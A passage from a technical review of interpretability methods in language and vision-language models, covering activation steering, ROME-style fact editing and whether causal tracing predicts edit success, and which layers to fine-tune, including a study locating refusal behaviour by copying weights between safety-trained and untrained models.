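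Steering often changed the model's verdict on a transcript without changing how it behaved. On high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the strongest steering gave an NIE of 1.34 for the verdict. Yet when the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, another model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. In one sycophancy test, steering made the model less inclined to report sycophancy (NIE −0.92) but raised the rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42, and their coherence dropped sharply. Since Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by the model's verdicts, steering at other layers might have changed its behaviour more.

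### Editing stored facts

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. Model editing changes the weights, so that the model gives a new answer from then on. ROME, an editing method from 2022, treats the output matrix W of an MLP as a memory, in which a key vector k for the subject retrieves a value vector v that holds the fact. To make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, ROME finds a value v* that makes "Sweden" likely and adjusts the matrix so that the old key retrieves it:

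W k = v becomes (W + Δ) k ≈ v*

Its developers used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing is any use for this. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing with noise on the subject, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by the share of the possible gain that it achieved:

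rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If tracing finds the place to edit, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to replace there with a new, false answer than facts with a weak one. The correlation between trace strength and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

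The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because nearly all the variation between layers must come from the last one. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Almost every edit succeeded, so tracing also had little left to predict. But that can't fully explain why tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

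Tracing helped a little more when the editing task resembled it, with the model trained to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing then explained about 3% of additional variation, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the trace.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can override that fact. Such a change may work at many layers, because each layer only adds to the others' output. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. They still see some use in tracing, because it had shown that the last token of the subject is the position that matters, and ROME does work better there.

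### When tracing and editing agree

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison in models that fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through the network and compared editing success with the strength of the trace in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

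Two other ways of locating the facts, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, agreed with tracing at 0.98 each, so Dream's low figure was not due to a faulty trace. The trace weakened after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working far beyond them. The best window for editing was still layers 4 to 7 in both models. In Dream, tracing identified roughly the right region but did not show that edits would also work in much of the rest of the model.

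LLaDA's 0.98 and GPT-J's −0.13 are compatible because Park and Jo compared layers, after averaging over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts at one layer. A trace can show which layers are good on average without showing which layer suits a particular fact. The 0.98 also rests on fewer independent measurements than the number of windows suggests, because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers. Park and Jo themselves chose where to edit by testing edits directly, which is the evidence needed to make that choice. Such a test should include paraphrases of the prompt and related facts that ought to stay the same.

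Even in the best layers, an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to location. Edits in LLaDA worked for 92% of one-token answers but much less often for longer ones. The method optimised each edit only for a fully blank answer, while the model also has to continue from half-filled ones. Including half-filled answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers from 39% to 73%, with the same layers and number of steps.

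### Changing what the model computes from

An edit that makes a model call a blue banana green may only have made the word "green" more likely. One way to test this is to ask another question that depends on the colour, such as whether the banana matches a green plate beside it. The answer should change to "yes" only if the edit changed the model's representation of the banana.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a text task where such a test has an exact answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the vector of the latest written state so that it encoded the opposite bit, without changing the written text. If the model computes from this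 vector, the next state it writes should be the altered state with the next move applied.

The edit produced the expected result in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Keeping the edit but swapping the next move changed the result to match, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer. Similarly, when Gandikota and colleagues patched the pointer in Qwen3-VL, the model read whichever letter was in the new panel.

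Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering in two other settings, a Qwen model that turned verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. The prompts contained examples with scrambled answers, so the models didn't know which task to do. A vector averaged from runs with correct examples restored the task. If it worked by recreating the model's natural state, then copying in the real activation from a correct run should work too. The table shows the effect of each edit at the last position, as a share of the effect of copying that activation at the chosen layer and every later one:

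| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from a correct run | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector shrunk to the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between correct and scrambled runs, so the steering worked without recreating the activation the model would normally have had at that layer. In Qwen, vectors built for other purposes worked about as well at the same length, so the effect there was not specific to the task's own direction.

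The copied activation's failure is less surprising given that the edit changed only the last position, at an early layer, and left the scrambled examples in place for later heads to attend to. The natural state may be spread over several positions, or the model may build it in higher layers. Shih and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they tested only one task and one layer per model, which they had chosen because steering worked well there. The comparison of lengths still takes little work, and studies of steering in vision-language models could report it.

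### Choosing which layers to train

Fine-tuning a few layers takes less compute than fine-tuning all of them, and locating a behaviour might show which few to choose. Good evidence for this would be that training the chosen layers improves the model more than training the same number of other layers on the same data. Finding where an earlier round of training had its effects is weaker evidence.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, provide evidence of this weaker kind for refusal in text-only models. In each of two pairs of models, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with one pair of 28-layer models. They kept a harmful request only if the safety-trained model refused it and the other model answered it.

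| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| Everything, lower half | 24 | 4 |
| Everything, upper half | 44 | 7 |

Copying the MLPs transferred far more refusal than copying attention, and the same was true in the smaller tests on both pairs. Copying the MLPs also transferred most of the false refusals. But MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention in these models, so some of the difference may come from copying more weights.

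The case for the middle layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues added MLP blocks of four layers one at a time, each time choosing the block that helped most, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches. But their lead over the next block was at most one request out of 30. In two searches they tied with other blocks, once because no block produced any refusals, and the researchers broke the ties by counting other safe replies. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 led layers 20 to 23 by only 13 refusals to 11, and the upper half of the network transferred more refusal than the lower half, which contains layers 8 to 11.

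The blocks also interact. In the larger test, refusals rose to 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 when the researchers added the last one, layers 0 to 3. A ranking of single blocks is therefore not enough to determine which combination to train. These results also don't show which layers to train so that a vision-language model refuses harmful pictures. The link between recognising harm and refusing seems to be weaker for pictures than for text.

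Palacios and colleagues ran the stronger test in vision-language models. Their blocking and skipping experiments had pointed to a region where the models process the image and begin to mix it with text. They fine-tuned only that region, layers 6 to 16 in LLaVA and 8 to 25 in OneVision, and matched or slightly exceeded the results of training every layer. Training only the layers outside the region did clearly worse, even though LLaVA has almost twice as many layers outside it as inside. They also trained groups of eight neighbouring layers at various depths, and the best groups in both models largely overlapped the region.

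Location predicted the gain here, though only for a broad band that covers half of OneVision's layers. Training time fell by only 14% for LLaVA and 24% for OneVision, partly because the training signal still has to pass back through all the later layers to reach the ones being trained. *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training* (2024) agrees on one point, finding that training the top eight layers gave the worst results in a comparison of ways to choose eight layers in a Bunny model based on Llama 3.

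The late layers seem to matter more for stopping a model from relying on stored knowledge. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on pairs of ordinary and altered photographs, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Training raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the trained model's middle layers into the original raised it to 24.3%, which is about a quarter of the full gain. As more layers were copied, accuracy rose most across the final 14 to 20 layers.

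This may reflect the task, since the choice between picture and stored knowledge happens fairly late in the models that Lietzow and colleagues studied. It may also reflect the method, because the copied layers had learned to work with the other trained layers and may do badly among untrained ones, as the paper warns. Training the middle layers alone would let them adapt, and might gain more than a quarter.

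*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) sets out a test of whether a ranking of layers predicts the gain from training them. The model, Llama 3.2 Vision, estimates the depth of floodwater from photographs, which it takes in through eight cross-attention layers. The test ranks these layers by several interpretability measures and compares training the high-ranked layers with training two low-ranked ones, layers 3 and 13. If the ranking is predictive, training the low-ranked layers should fail to teach the model the task.

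Deliberately training the "wrong" layers is a good idea, but the comparison is uneven because the favoured sets contain three, five or six layers and the rejected set contains only two. The paper also describes layers 3 and 13 as having the lowest scores, although layer 8 scores lower (0.295) than layer 13 (0.381). Layer 8 appears in two of the favoured sets, so the selection involved judgement as well as the ranking. In a later study of the same task, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026), no single cut-off in the ranking worked satisfactorily for choosing layers. The researchers instead tried combinations of layers on validation data, and trained layers 8, 18, 23, 33 and 38 in one of their final models.

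Some effects of fine-tuning can be reproduced by steering. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned LLaVA to pay more attention to places, colours or sentiments. They grouped the original model's activations into concepts, and for each concept k they averaged the change from the original activation a to the fine-tuned activation b over the images where that concept was strongest:

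Δ_k = mean(b − a)

Adding the vector Δ_k to the original concept brought it close to a fine-tuned one in most cases. Obtaining these vectors requires fine-tuning the model once, but they can then be applied to the original model without changing its weights. Matching concepts shows only that the activations are similar, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the steered model also answers like the fine-tuned one.
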